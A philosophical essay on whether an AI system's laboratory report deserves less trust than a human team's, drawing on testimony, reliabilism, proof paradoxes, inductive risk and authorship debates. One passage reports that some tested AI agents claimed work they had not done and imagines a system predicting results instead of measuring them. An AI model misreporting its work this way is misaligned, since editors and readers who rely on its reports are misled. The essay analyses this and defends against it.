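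The paired reports give her a record for each source. Hinchman says that a hearer with such evidence doesn't need to trust the speaker and can treat her as a "truth-gauge". He also thinks the speaker could fairly feel slighted, since she offered her word and the hearer treated it as a gauge reading.

Editors slight authors in this way all the time. When the editor asks for the readings from all forty dishes, she declines to take the team's word. A paper that sets out its methods and data resembles another of Hinchman's examples, in which someone says that the Liar Paradox is older than St Paul, then adds that you shouldn't take their word for it and names an ancient book to check. On Hinchman's account, that person still asserts the claim but has withdrawn the invitation to trust. With a paper on tumour cells, the invitation is only partly withdrawn, because most readers can't inspect the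 dishes.

### Whether a guarantee makes a claim more likely

Jennifer Lackey, whose *Learning from Words* (2008) holds that knowledge from testimony depends on both speaker and hearer, objects that taking responsibility for a claim adds no evidence that it is true. Her counterexample is an eavesdropper who knows as much about the speaker as the intended listener does. He has just as good a reason to believe what he hears, even though the speaker has promised him nothing.

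Schmitt develops similar objections in *The Assurance View of Testimony*. He grants that an assurance can give someone a practical reason to trust the speaker. For example, the editor might want to stay on good terms with the team. But that reason has no bearing on whether the compound slows tumour cells.

Moran has a reply to the complaint that a liar's assurance would be as good as anyone's. Schmitt sets it out as a two-tier view. An assurance gives the hearer some reason to believe, but whether it is a good reason depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is sincere and has done the work needed to support the claim.

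It also weakens the comparison with promising that Moran relies on. As Schmitt points out, a promise binds even if made irresponsibly, and a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one. But an irresponsible assurance gives no good reason to believe anything. For the editor, then, the quality of the team's assurance depends on the team's honesty and care, and the effects of both already show up in its track record.

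The team also vouched for its earlier reports, including the wrong ones, so its record already reflects the guarantee. The editor therefore can't count the guarantee as a further reason to believe a report, and she has no more reason to doubt a report because the guarantee is missing.

A supporter of the assurance view can accept all of this. Hinchman writes about being entitled to believe a claim, not about how probable the claim is, so his view is consistent with a credence of 90% in both reports. His view explains well who can complain. On his account, a speaker who tells you something she can't support has misled you, and you can hold that against her. So if the team had no good grounds for its result, it has wronged the editor. If the AI system had none, the editor is like someone who used a faulty thermometer, and any complaint she has is against whoever supplied the system.

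That difference is about blame, and it gives the editor no reason to believe the report less. It affects acceptance only through the practical benefits of having someone to question and correct the work, and she has already counted those benefits.

### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises the problem for science in particular. She starts from the widely held view, going back to Hardwig, that scientists who work together must trust one another. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, she distinguishes trust from mere reliance on the grounds that a person you trust can betray you, while something you only rely on can at most disappoint you. Even checks such as peer review depend on trusting the reviewers to be honest and thorough.

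Scientists also depend on instruments. On the accepted view, as Koskinen reconstructs it, a scientist may rely on an instrument she doesn't understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Many AI applications don't meet this condition because their calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow completely. The applications can't take responsibility themselves, so scientists can't trust them in the demanding sense, and to that extent they rely on them blindly.

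She considers several solutions. Philosophers could settle for reliability, treat an AI application as a sort of incomplete agent, or treat it and its user as one extended agent for which the user is responsible. She argues that all of these conflict with the accepted view of trust in science. But her conclusion is about that view, and a finding may be just as likely to be true even if philosophers lack a good account of why scientists are entitled to rely on it.

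Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, had already argued that reliability is enough, at least for computer simulations. They call a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who can't access and check every step of its justification. Most computational science is opaque to humans in this sense, and no amount of effort would change that.

Their comparison is with mathematics. Nobody can check every whole number, yet mathematicians prove statements about all of them by methods such as induction. Likewise, they argue, a researcher can be justified in believing the result of a computation without following each step, if the process that produced it is reliable. They call this position "computational reliabilism" and name four sources of evidence for reliability:

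- verification and validation, which test whether the program calculates what it should and whether its results fit the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the result survives reasonable changes to the model;
- the history of successes and failures with the method;
- the knowledge of experts who build and use it.

The editor's 10% figure belongs to the third. She could get evidence of the second by having the analysis rerun with a different method of fitting the growth curves. Experts in cell culture could tell her whether the forty dishes were a sensible test.

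Durán and Formanek discuss the critic Julian Newman, who thinks opacity is mostly a symptom of poor software engineering, since a well-built program consists of parts that people can check separately. They reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose. Newman's remedy is in any case hard to apply to a language model, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by an engineer.

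Durán has since extended the approach from simulations to algorithms more broadly, but it still covers only part of what the editor needs. A reliable analysis of growth readings doesn't help if the robot put the compound in the wrong dishes. The replications in the example are better evidence here than any test of the software, because they show how often the whole process, from choosing the compound to writing the text, produces a true report.

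This helps with the remaining worry from Hardwig, that a chain of trust has to end with a person who has reasons for the claim. The chain for the AI system's report ends with the laboratory researchers who repeated the system's earlier work. They have reasons to think the system is usually right, but no reasons specific to this compound.

Lackey has a well-known example that counts against requiring everyone who passes on a claim to believe it. A schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds teaches it accurately because it is on the syllabus, and her pupils learn from her that humans evolved. A defender of Hardwig can fairly answer that biologists earlier in the chain had the evidence and believed the claim. The AI system's report may have no such person behind it until somebody studies the log.

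If knowledge has to start with a person who has grasped the evidence, the editor may know that the first compound works but doesn't know that the second does. She would still be right to bet on either at the same odds. The requirement may be worth keeping as an account of what science is for, since a field whose findings nobody understood would have lost something most scientists value. But it gives no reason to expect more than one such report in ten to be wrong.

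### Whether an AI system can give its word

The assurance argument also assumes that AI systems can't tell people things the way authors do. Philosophers disagree about this. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggest the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that people use much as they use testimony. They distinguish it from testimony partly because machines lack the moral worth of a human witness. They also say that machines follow scripts and can't easily adapt to a new context, but this is no longer true of a system that can plan an experiment and write it up.

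In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn propose two requirements for making assertions. The speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction the speaker. They argue that a language model with further training for accuracy may meet the first requirement but fails the second. If they are right, an AI system makes no assertions because it can't be sanctioned, so the editor shouldn't count the lack of sanctions and the lack of assertion as separate reasons for caution. They allow that a person can assert something through an AI system's words, much as a minister can through a spokesman.

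Ryan Miller, who wants journals to accept AI authors, uses an argument of Wittgenstein's to reach the opposite conclusion. Using a language means following rules, and nothing can follow a rule unless it can break it. A language model breaks a rule when it invents a fact, so its statements can fail to meet a standard. If critics say that the model isn't really using language, Miller replies that in that case it can't have made a scientific contribution, so the question of its responsibility doesn't come up.

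This shows at most that the AI system's statements can be right or wrong. Moran and Hinchman also require that the speaker has committed to answer to a particular hearer. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule even if he never promised anyone a fair game. Miller also counts a model as able to learn from a mistake because its developer can use the mistake in further training, but that improves later reports and doesn't help an editor who relied on an earlier one.

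On Hinchman's definition, whether an AI system can give its word depends on whether it can intend its readers to gain a right to believe, and it is unsettled whether such systems have intentions at all. The editor doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle this, because one in ten of the system's reports would be wrong either way.

### Evidence about a crowd and evidence about one report

Lawyers and philosophers have long worried about verdicts that rest on statistics alone, a problem known as the proof paradox. One standard case comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In a version with numbers to match the paired reports, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 100 paid and the rest sneaked in. The organisers sue a spectator picked at random. There is a 90% chance that he didn't pay, and a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone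 thinks it would be wrong to find against him on this evidence.

Now suppose that half the crowd paid, and a witness who gets such things right nine times in ten says she saw this spectator climb the fence. The chance that he didn't pay is again 90%, but a court could properly rely on her. So something other than probability seems to matter.

The editor's evidence for the AI system's report looks worryingly like the organisers' case. She knows that 90% of such reports are right and that this report is of that kind, but nobody has vouched for it.

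In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the spectator climbed the fence, that caused the witness to say so, but it had little or no effect on the proportion of the crowd who hadn't paid. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference by whether the evidence is "sensitive", meaning that it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the figures for the crowd would have been practically the same.

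By either test, the AI system's report is like the witness's testimony. The system tests each compound and reports a slowing for 81% of those that work but only 1% of those that don't. If this compound didn't work, the system would almost certainly not have reported a slowing. The report is still the evidence about the compound, and the editor uses the track record to decide how much weight to give it, just as a court uses "right nine times in ten" to weigh the witness's testimony.

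Bayes' rule shows how much each case depends on statistics about the group and how much on evidence about the individual. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Case | Odds that the claim is true, before the evidence | How many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Odds afterwards |
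|---|---|---|---|
| Rodeo, crowd figures only | 9 to 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Rodeo, with the witness | 1 to 1 | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| University team's report | 1 to 3 | 27 | 9 to 1 |
| AI system's report | 1 to 9 | 81 | 9 to 1 |

All four claims have a 90% chance of being true. But the AI system's report is the least like the crowd figures, because it depends least on the starting odds. The human team's report depends more on them, since its members are good at choosing compounds that were likely to work anyway. If bare statistics were the problem, the editor would have slightly more reason to worry about the human team's report.

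An AI system's report could end up in the top row if the system skipped the experiment and predicted the result from the compound's chemical relatives. It would then have written the same report whether or not the compound slowed the cells. Some of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested did claim work that they hadn't done. Even if the system's predictions were right 90% of the time, the report would add nothing to what a chemist could have predicted, and a reader who took it for a measurement would count the same evidence twice. Logged readings from the forty dishes would show that the system had run the experiment. A report from a team that invented its data would have the same problem, and the editor can ask the team for the same proof.

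In *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), Lara Buchak draws a broader lesson from cases like the rodeo. Suppose someone has stolen your phone, and only Jake and Barbara were in the room. If all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, your credence that Jake took it should be about 91%. It would still be wrong to believe that he did, or to blame him. If somebody saw him take it, you could believe he did and blame him, even if you were no more confident than the statistics made you. Buchak concludes that belief responds to a different kind of evidence from credence, and that blame depends on belief.

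Her argument could support a version of the discount in which the editor gives both reports 90% credence but believes only the team's. That version would work only if the AI system's report were like the statistic about men, but the report describes an actual test. The case also gets much of its force from the unfairness to Jake, and concluding too quickly that a compound slows tumour growth isn't unfair to the compound.

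The unfairness arises again when a finding concerns a person. Suppose an AI system screens manuscripts for fraud and flags every paper written in a certain style, because 90% of past papers in that style were fakes. An editor who accused an author on this basis would treat him as the organisers treated the spectator. She should want evidence from his own data first, and want it just as much if a human investigator had flagged the paper for the same reason.

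Enoch and his colleagues defend the rule against bare statistics because of its effect on behaviour, not because they think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. If organisers could win with crowd figures alone, a spectator would gain nothing by paying, because paying wouldn't protect him from being sued.

Operators of AI systems could face the same problem. If the editor accepted or rejected reports based only on the 10% figure, an operator who paid another laboratory to repeat the experiment would be no better off than one who didn't. One more wrong report in 1,000 would raise the error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. She therefore has a reason to look at what was done for each report before she accepts it. The same reason applies if she judges a research team by its university's record, and it doesn't change how likely either report is to be true.

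### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Testing can never make it certain that a compound works, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

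A simple calculation shows how the stakes set the standard. Suppose that acting on the tumour result gains *G* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false. With a credence of *p*, acting is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which means that *p* has to be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). If a laboratory would gain as much from a true result as it would lose on a false one, any credence above 50% is enough to order a second batch of the compound. If a doctor would do 49 times as much harm by acting on a false result as good by acting on a true one, she needs more than 98%. At 90%, both of the paired reports pass the first test and fail the second.

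The editor can do this calculation herself, and it makes no difference who produced the report. Richard Jeffrey made much the same point against Rudner in 1956, when he argued that scientists can report probabilities and leave others to decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist must decide that the evidence for a probability of 90% is good enough before reporting it.

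Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that researchers make such decisions before any probability appears in their paper. Her examples include studies of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, and leaving those slides out makes regulators more likely to permit a dangerous one.

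The three missing dishes are a choice of this kind. If their cells looked slightly contaminated, someone had to decide how much contamination was too much. So was the decision about how large a difference in growth counts as a slowing. Suppose the AI system could have used a stricter or a more lenient rule on the same 10,000 compounds, of which 1,000 work:

| Rule | Working compounds reported | Useless compounds reported | Share of reports that are wrong | Working compounds missed |
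|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 600 | 18 | 3% | 400 |
| The one it used | 810 | 90 | 10% | 190 |
| More lenient | 950 | 450 | 32% | 50 |

The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a working compound compared with reporting a useless one. If the two are about equally bad, the rule the system used does the least harm. The stricter rule is better if a miss is less than about a third as bad as a false report, and the lenient rule is better if a miss is more than about two and a half times as bad. A company screening thousands of compounds cheaply might prefer the lenient rule, and a hospital about to start a trial would want the strict one.

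In *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), Torsten Wilholt points out that researchers have to balance the reliability of their positive results, the reliability of their negative results and how often they reach a definite result. A good balance depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. He argues that a reader who relies on a finding therefore also relies on the researchers to have cared about those consequences in the right way. Koskinen cites this as one reason why trust between scientists has to be moral, and why AI applications aren't suitable objects of that trust.

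This argument comes closer than the others to identifying something an error rate leaves out. Another system might report 405 working compounds and 45 useless ones. Its reports would also be wrong 10% of the time, but it would miss 595 working compounds instead of 190. An editor who knew only that the two systems had equal error rates couldn't tell that one of them missed more than half of the working compounds.

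Even so, the argument gives her no reason to trust a positive report less, unless the system has changed its rule since other laboratories measured its error rate. That rate already reflects how strict the rule was when they measured it.

The argument does bear on acceptance. When nobody supervised the work, it is quite possible that no one considered what harm a mistake could do. The system may have settled doubtful cases in whatever way its training encouraged. A developer who rewarded it for results that customers found exciting could have made it lenient about contaminated dishes without ever considering that issue. A human team can also be lenient for bad reasons, such as wanting a publication, and an editor cannot conclude from Wilholt's argument that a particular team chose well. But the team's members at least know that patients might one day take the drug, and they can be ashamed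 of having ignored that.

Shared conventions make up for some of this. If every laboratory in a field reports a slowing only when chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time, readers know part of the rule without trusting anyone's judgment. An AI system can follow the same convention, and readers can check its log to confirm that it did. Conventions rarely settle smaller questions, such as how cloudy a dish has to be before it counts as contaminated.

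For those, the editor can ask to see how the system treated the doubtful dishes and have it repeat the analysis with every doubtful dish counted against the compound. If the compound still appears to work, it hardly matters who chose the original rule. If the result disappears, she has learned that it depended on a choice that perhaps nobody made deliberately. She would have learned the same from the university team's data.

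*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people responsible for using any computer system can't just assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. So someone still has to weigh the risks when no author has. If the editor prints the AI system's report, she is deciding that 90% is good enough for whatever her readers are likely to do with it. She could reasonably print it as a lead for other laboratories but refuse to print it as advice to doctors.

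A patient harmed by a false result might also object that nobody had thought about her when deciding how much evidence was enough. That is a complaint about fairness, and she could make it even if the university team's report would have put her at as much risk. Her complaint doesn't make the compound less likely to work, but it is a good reason for someone to consider the risk to patients before either report influences their treatment.

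## Compare with human research that no single author can answer for

The university team in the paired reports is small enough that its head could probably answer for the whole paper. Much human research has no such person, yet readers rely on some of it without reservation. That gives the editor a way to test the case for penalising the AI system's report:

1. If the lack of an answerable author justifies a penalty on its own, it justifies the same penalty on human work.
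2. Readers are right to rely fully on some human work that no author can answer for.
3. So the lack of an answerable author doesn't justify a penalty on its own.

A defender of the penalty could reject the second step by arguing that readers trust such work too much, or that several people together do answer for it. The conclusion is also narrow, because if the human work has some other safeguard that the AI system's report lacks, the editor may treat the two differently for that reason.

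### Levy's case against the authorship rule

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) made a similar comparison to criticise COPE's rule that AI tools can't be authors. He takes the rule to be about answerability, which he thinks requires being in a position to assert a paper's conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods, not just being able to reply to questions. He accepts that AI systems can't do this, but argues that many human authors can't either.

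A coauthor who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis. Usually a lead author or a small group can answer for the whole paper, but Levy thinks that for a growing number of important papers nobody can. When a medical trial takes place at many sites, no single person can verify that everyone collected and analysed the data properly. Some sciences use computer models whose development nobody can now reconstruct, so nobody can fully answer for the results.

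The last of the ICMJE's four criteria requires authors to be accountable for all of the work by making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any doubts. Levy finds this too weak if it only means being able to set up checks, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could do that. This is a fair objection to using the criterion as a test of authorship, but it matters less to the editor, who doesn't mind whether a scientist or a coordinator finds the readings from the missing dishes.

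Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop responsibility as a criterion and list anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, but they might then have to admit that some AI systems should already be authors. They could enforce the criterion strictly and give contributors who don't meet it a lesser status, "authorship-lite", but this would leave many important papers with no author. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution. That would change current practice least, and it would still exclude AI systems, which in his view can't take responsibility for even part of a paper.

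He doesn't choose among these options, and only the first would allow AI systems to be authors. He also doesn't count how many authors could answer for their papers, so "many" rests on examples and earlier philosophical work. His argument is about who may sign a paper. It bears on how far to trust a paper only if readers are also right to rely on papers that nobody can answer for.

### When each author answers for a part

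Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that Levy's third option is the correct reading of the existing rule. Pär Segerdahl explains on The Ethics Blog that, in their view, authors answer for the parts they understand. If authors suspect a problem elsewhere, they must also raise it and help get it investigated, both during the research and after publication.

That duty can be valuable even if nobody understands the whole paper. If ten coauthors each have an independent 20% chance of noticing and reporting a fault, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. Ten copies of the same AI system would probably do worse, because they would tend to miss the same faults.

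A paper can be wrong even when every author can defend their own part. Suppose a technician records the time between measurements in hours and an analyst assumes the figures are in days. Both do their jobs correctly, but every growth rate in the paper is wrong by a factor of 24.

Who has to catch such a mistake depends on how the group shares accountability. Habgood-Coote, in *What's the Point of Authors?*, distinguishes four arrangements:

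| Who is accountable | What the arrangement encourages | Who answers for the mix-up of hours and days |
|---|---|---|
| Every author, for the whole paper | Everyone double-checks everything, which takes a lot of work | All of them |
| One author, for the whole paper | Less work, but less thorough checking | That author |
| Each author, for their own part | Less work, but less thorough checking | Possibly nobody |
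| The group as a whole | The institution sets up its own review and quality control | The group, through whoever speaks for it |

Habgood-Coote would abolish the status of author and divide its duties among separate roles. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) writes that Brian Earp and colleagues have good reasons to think generative AI will force journals to split up authorship.

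### Value judgements that nobody can trace

Levy builds on work about "radically collaborative" research, in which many specialists at different institutions contribute to a study and nobody has an overview of it. Kukla (2012), in *Author TBD*, argues that this kind of research, the gold standard in medicine, is in an important sense "unauthored". Freedman (2015), in *Group Accountability Versus Justified Belief*, describes one of Kukla's examples, a 2011 issue of the New England Journal of Medicine. Its five original research articles had between 6 and 27 authors each, most of them writing on behalf of larger groups, and appendices listed hundreds more people.

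Kukla worries most about inductive risk, because the many people who settle doubtful cases in a large study may weigh false positives and false negatives differently. The values behind the result may then be "buried so far down that they are impossible to retrieve", in a passage that Freedman quotes. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Kukla doubt that anyone can then vouch for a coherent justification of how the study reached its results.

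Suppose ten hospitals test a drug on 1,000 patients. Tumours clearly shrink in 300 patients, and the scans of another 100 are doubtful. The success rate is 40% if every hospital counts the doubtful scans as successes and 30% if none does. If each hospital chose its own rule and didn't record it, the published rate could be anywhere from 30% to 40%, and no author could tell a regulator how leniently the doubtful scans had been counted.

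A well-documented AI system that read all the scans could be easier than ten hospitals to hold to account for how the doubtful ones were classified. Anyone with its log could look up how it classified each one, though not how its training had influenced those choices.

Freedman replies to Kukla that whether anyone can account for a study is separate from whether a reader is justified in believing it. In her view, the more a reader cares whether a claim is true, the more evidence she needs. Kukla had objected that the reader's sources also set their standards of evidence by their own interests, as do their sources, and so on. Freedman answers that the reader only has to meet her own standard. Suppose a tennis fan hears from a stranger, and then from her partner, that her favourite player has lost. She can be justified in believing it even if the stranger was careless and the partner was joking,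 because she has only been unlucky.

On this view, the editor doesn't need to trace every value judgement before relying on either of the paired reports. But if she learns that the hospitals used different, unrecorded rules, she has evidence that the drug trial's figure may be too high, and she can't dismiss the problem as bad luck. This statistical reason for caution would apply equally to an AI system that had changed its rule halfway through.

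The philosopher Søren Klausen had argued that accountability is desirable but that scientific knowledge doesn't require it. Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, has no argument against this, but wonders how he could then tell science from gossip. Gossip often starts with an eyewitness, but nobody answers for it once it has become something "everybody knows". He concludes only that philosophers should look more closely at large collaborations before approving of them, not that such collaborations do bad science.

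Records are at least part of the reason to trust research that no single author can answer for. A physicist can reanalyse stored data but can't do the same with hearsay. By that standard, an AI system's report isn't hearsay if it includes the full readings and log, though it comes close without them.

### A physics paper with 5,154 authors

In May 2015, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, published a measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. According to Habgood-Coote, the paper listed 5,154 authors, a significant number of whom were already dead. The list came from the membership of the two projects, and many members had not contributed to the research or the writing, or even read the paper. CERN, he says, doesn't collect information about who worked on a particular paper. So not every listed author could answer for part of the paper, though the people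 who did the analysis presumably could.

Physicists still use the result without discounting it for its author list. This is good support for Levy, since their full trust in the measurement doesn't depend on one person who can vouch for all of it.

But readers have other grounds for trusting it. Before either collaboration submits a paper, members who didn't do the analysis review it. ATLAS and CMS are also separate detectors, run by separate teams, and their measurements of the mass agreed. A hidden fault in one detector would be unlikely to occur in the other.

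The collaborations can also answer for their research as groups. *When Authorship Isn't Enough*, an interview study of this community, observes that research collaborations become more like organisations as they grow. In *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, Palermos (2022) holds that a research team can be responsible as a group, and explores how its members might still be responsible as individuals.

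The AI system's report has had no internal review or second experiment, and no organisation vouches for it. The editor can therefore rely on the Higgs measurement and still ask for an outside group to repeat the AI system's experiment without being inconsistent.

A paper with many contributors can still have an author who can answer for it. Habgood-Coote describes how Gaspard de Prony employed political refugees and out-of-work hairdressers to calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition and subtraction. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg argue that only Prony, perhaps with the mathematicians who helped him, could vouch for the tables, because he controlled the method. Someone who directs hundreds of AI agents could be in Prony's position if they understand the method and control how the agents apply it, but the Anthropic staff member who left every mathematical choice to the model was not.

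### Pseudonymous and posthumous papers

In 1908, William Sealy Gosset published the statistical method now called Student's t-test under the name "Student", because his employer, the Guinness brewery, didn't let staff publish under their own names. He was still partly accountable. Karl Pearson, who edited the journal, knew Gosset and could question him. Gosset also kept publishing as "Student", so a bad paper could have damaged that name's reputation. His case therefore gives Levy little support. Today, trust in the test rests on the mathematics, which R. A. Fisher later proved rigorously and any statistician can check.

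Other authors have hidden their names for safety. *Against Authorship*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, mentions the Journal of Controversial Ideas, which was founded partly because signing papers on some topics seemed unreasonably dangerous. An editor who knows who wrote such a paper can still question the author. A paper whose author nobody could identify or reach would be a closer match for the AI system's report. Most editors would probably want to see the data before printing an experiment from such a source, and they would be right to want the same from the AI system.

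Bayes' rule comes from a posthumous paper. Thomas Bayes died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price prepared the essay for the Royal Society, which published it in 1763. Bayes could no longer explain or correct the essay, but Price had studied the argument and could discuss it, and readers could follow it for themselves.

An experiment is harder to defend after its author dies. Suppose the only author of a tumour report dies the day after submitting it. The editor should remain 90% confident in its finding, because the death isn't evidence about the compound. But she can't ask the author about the three missing dishes, so she might reasonably refuse to print the report until she has the readings or another laboratory has repeated the work.

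A defender of the penalty can correctly point out that the dead author had a reputation to lose while doing the experiment, and the AI system never did. Posthumous papers show only that a finding doesn't become less credible when accountability ends, not that accountability made no difference during the work. But if accountability made the author more careful, the 10% error rate already includes that benefit.

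### Ghostwritten medical papers

In a typical ghostwritten paper, a drug company's writer produces the draft and academics who did little of the work sign it, so the named authors may be unable to explain the data. BSPS notes that ghost authors don't have to disclose their funding, because they aren't listed. Habgood-Coote says that as many as a fifth of papers in medical journals have ghost authors. The true share is probably lower, because the survey he cites also counted papers with honorary authors, who are listed but did too little to qualify.

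Kukla argues that ghostwriting is continuous with accepted authorship practices. Levy takes up Kukla's point that a ghostwriter is sometimes no worse placed to take responsibility for a paper than its official authors. The natural reply is that journals condemn ghostwriting and accept large collaborations. Kukla could say this only shows that journals are inconsistent, but ghostwriting conceals who wrote a paper and often who paid for it, whereas ATLAS and CMS published their membership.

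Hidden commercial interests can also make a paper less reliable. Suppose that one paper in five is ghostwritten, and that 25% of ghostwritten papers are wrong, compared with 10% of openly written ones. A reader who can't tell them apart should expect 13% of all papers to be wrong. If she learns that a particular paper is ghostwritten, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is wrong to 25%, so she has an ordinary statistical reason to discount it.

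Ghostwriting is therefore a poor example for Levy's side, since readers who know about it don't fully trust the paper. But it shows that a signature doesn't prove that anyone can answer for the work. A person who signs an AI-produced paper without studying it is in much the same position as an academic who signs a company's draft. The editor should ask that person her questions about the missing dishes before giving the signature any weight.

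### Choosing a fair comparison

To apply the consistency test, the editor should compare the AI system's report with a human report that has the same error rate, records and outside checks. She could imagine a report from a group of people who worked under a project name, had the same 10% error rate, and then disbanded without leaving the readings from the forty dishes. If she would print the group's report as it stands, she can't refuse the AI system's report merely because nobody answers for it. If she would first ask the group for an outside repeat, she should ask for one here too.

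She can also imagine that the AI system's report has the same safeguards as the Higgs measurement. In that case, people who didn't run the system have reviewed the analysis, a second laboratory has tested the compound separately and got the same result, and a lasting organisation keeps the data and handles complaints. If she would still trust the report less than a human one with the same safeguards, she is applying a provenance penalty. The lack of a single answerable author can't justify that penalty, because the Higgs measurement has no such author either.

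## Look for a person or institution to answer in the AI system's place

The AI system can't answer for its report on the tumour cells, but somebody else might agree to. A "guarantor" takes responsibility for an entire work, including the parts that others did. The editor could accept a scientist as guarantor, or perhaps the company that built the system. She could also look for a formal proof, which leaves a guarantor less to vouch for, or an identifier, which makes a guarantor easier to find. These substitutes aren't interchangeable. Someone may be able to withdraw a paper without being able to explain it, or may have the expertise to explain it but nothing to lose if it is wrong.

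### A scientist who signs for the system

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that because AI agents can't be authors, the scientists who use them are responsible for overseeing and managing the agents carefully, disclosing accurately what the agents did, and addressing questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

A guarantor who joins after the work is finished can meet only two of these. If the operator recruits a cell biologist to sign the AI system's report, she can say what the system did and answer questions about it, but she can't supervise the experiment. At best, she can study the log, rerun the analysis and perhaps have someone repeat the experiment.

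Disclosure can be very detailed. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper by the mathematician Johannes Schmitt that labels every paragraph as written by a human or an AI and links to the instructions and transcripts. The labels show readers where each passage came from, but adding them takes a lot of time. According to a summary of a Science report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, Véronique Kiermer, chief scientific officer of the publisher PLOS, told Science that she wants researchers to disclose their use of AI but thinks requiring them to report mere spelling corrections would be meaningless.

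In the same report, David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, says people can't morally take responsibility for something they don't understand. He thinks nobody should publish an AI system's work if no human understands it. He also expects a responsible scientist to oversee each step the system takes.

Resnik's view fits answerability well, because a signatory who doesn't know why three dishes are missing can only pass the question on. But correction requires much less understanding. Someone who has never followed the growth analysis can still archive the readings, pay another laboratory to repeat the experiment, and withdraw the paper if the repeat fails. The editor can accept a promise to do these things, as long as she doesn't treat it as an explanation of the result.

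The bioethicist Brian Earp suggests that at least one human could act as a "certifying author", who checks and confirms the final results of an AI-produced paper. How much a certifier's signature should raise the editor's confidence depends on which reports the certifiers refuse to sign. Suppose they examine 1,000 of the AI system's reports, of which 100 are wrong. They refuse to sign 50 of the wrong reports and 20 of the correct ones. That leaves 930 signed reports with 50 errors, so a signed report has about a 95% chance of being right. If the certifiers had signed everything, the editor would have someone to contact about each report, but the chance of its being right would still be 90%.

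An institution can be a better guarantor than an individual if people will use the report for years. A university can keep the readings and assign new complaints to someone else after the certifying author retires. But it can't explain an argument that none of its staff has studied, so ideally the editor would have both an institution and an individual as guarantors.

### Blame without control

A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

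One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions and made serious mistakes. She argues that blaming the pilots draws attention away from how the automation helped put them in that position.

Something similar could happen with the AI system's report. Suppose the operator asks a junior researcher to certify it on the day of submission. The researcher receives the finished text but not the log, and he has no authority to delay the paper. If the missing dishes hid a failed experiment, the retraction will carry his name, even though the operator decided to run the system unsupervised.

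Penalising him would do little to prevent the next mistake. Sanctions deter carelessness when the person facing them can choose to be careful. He couldn't have checked the dishes, and the operator, who saved time by not checking them, loses nothing.

His signature would be worth more if he had the full log, enough time to study it and the right to refuse. Before relying on his signature, the editor can ask whether he had these and how many reports he has turned down. A certifier who has signed hundreds without refusing any is more likely to be signing without checking than to be working with an excellent system.

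### OpenAI as guarantor of its own results

A developer has far more control over its system than someone who signs at the last minute. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results from an internal version of the company's Astra model, including new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in many dimensions. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into code that a computer could check. The company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness", although the model had produced the arguments.

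OpenAI said that claiming human authorship would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. It also acknowledged the concerns of signatories to the Leiden Declaration, which calls for credit and responsibility to stay with humans. Under OpenAI's approach, the company takes responsibility for work credited to the model.

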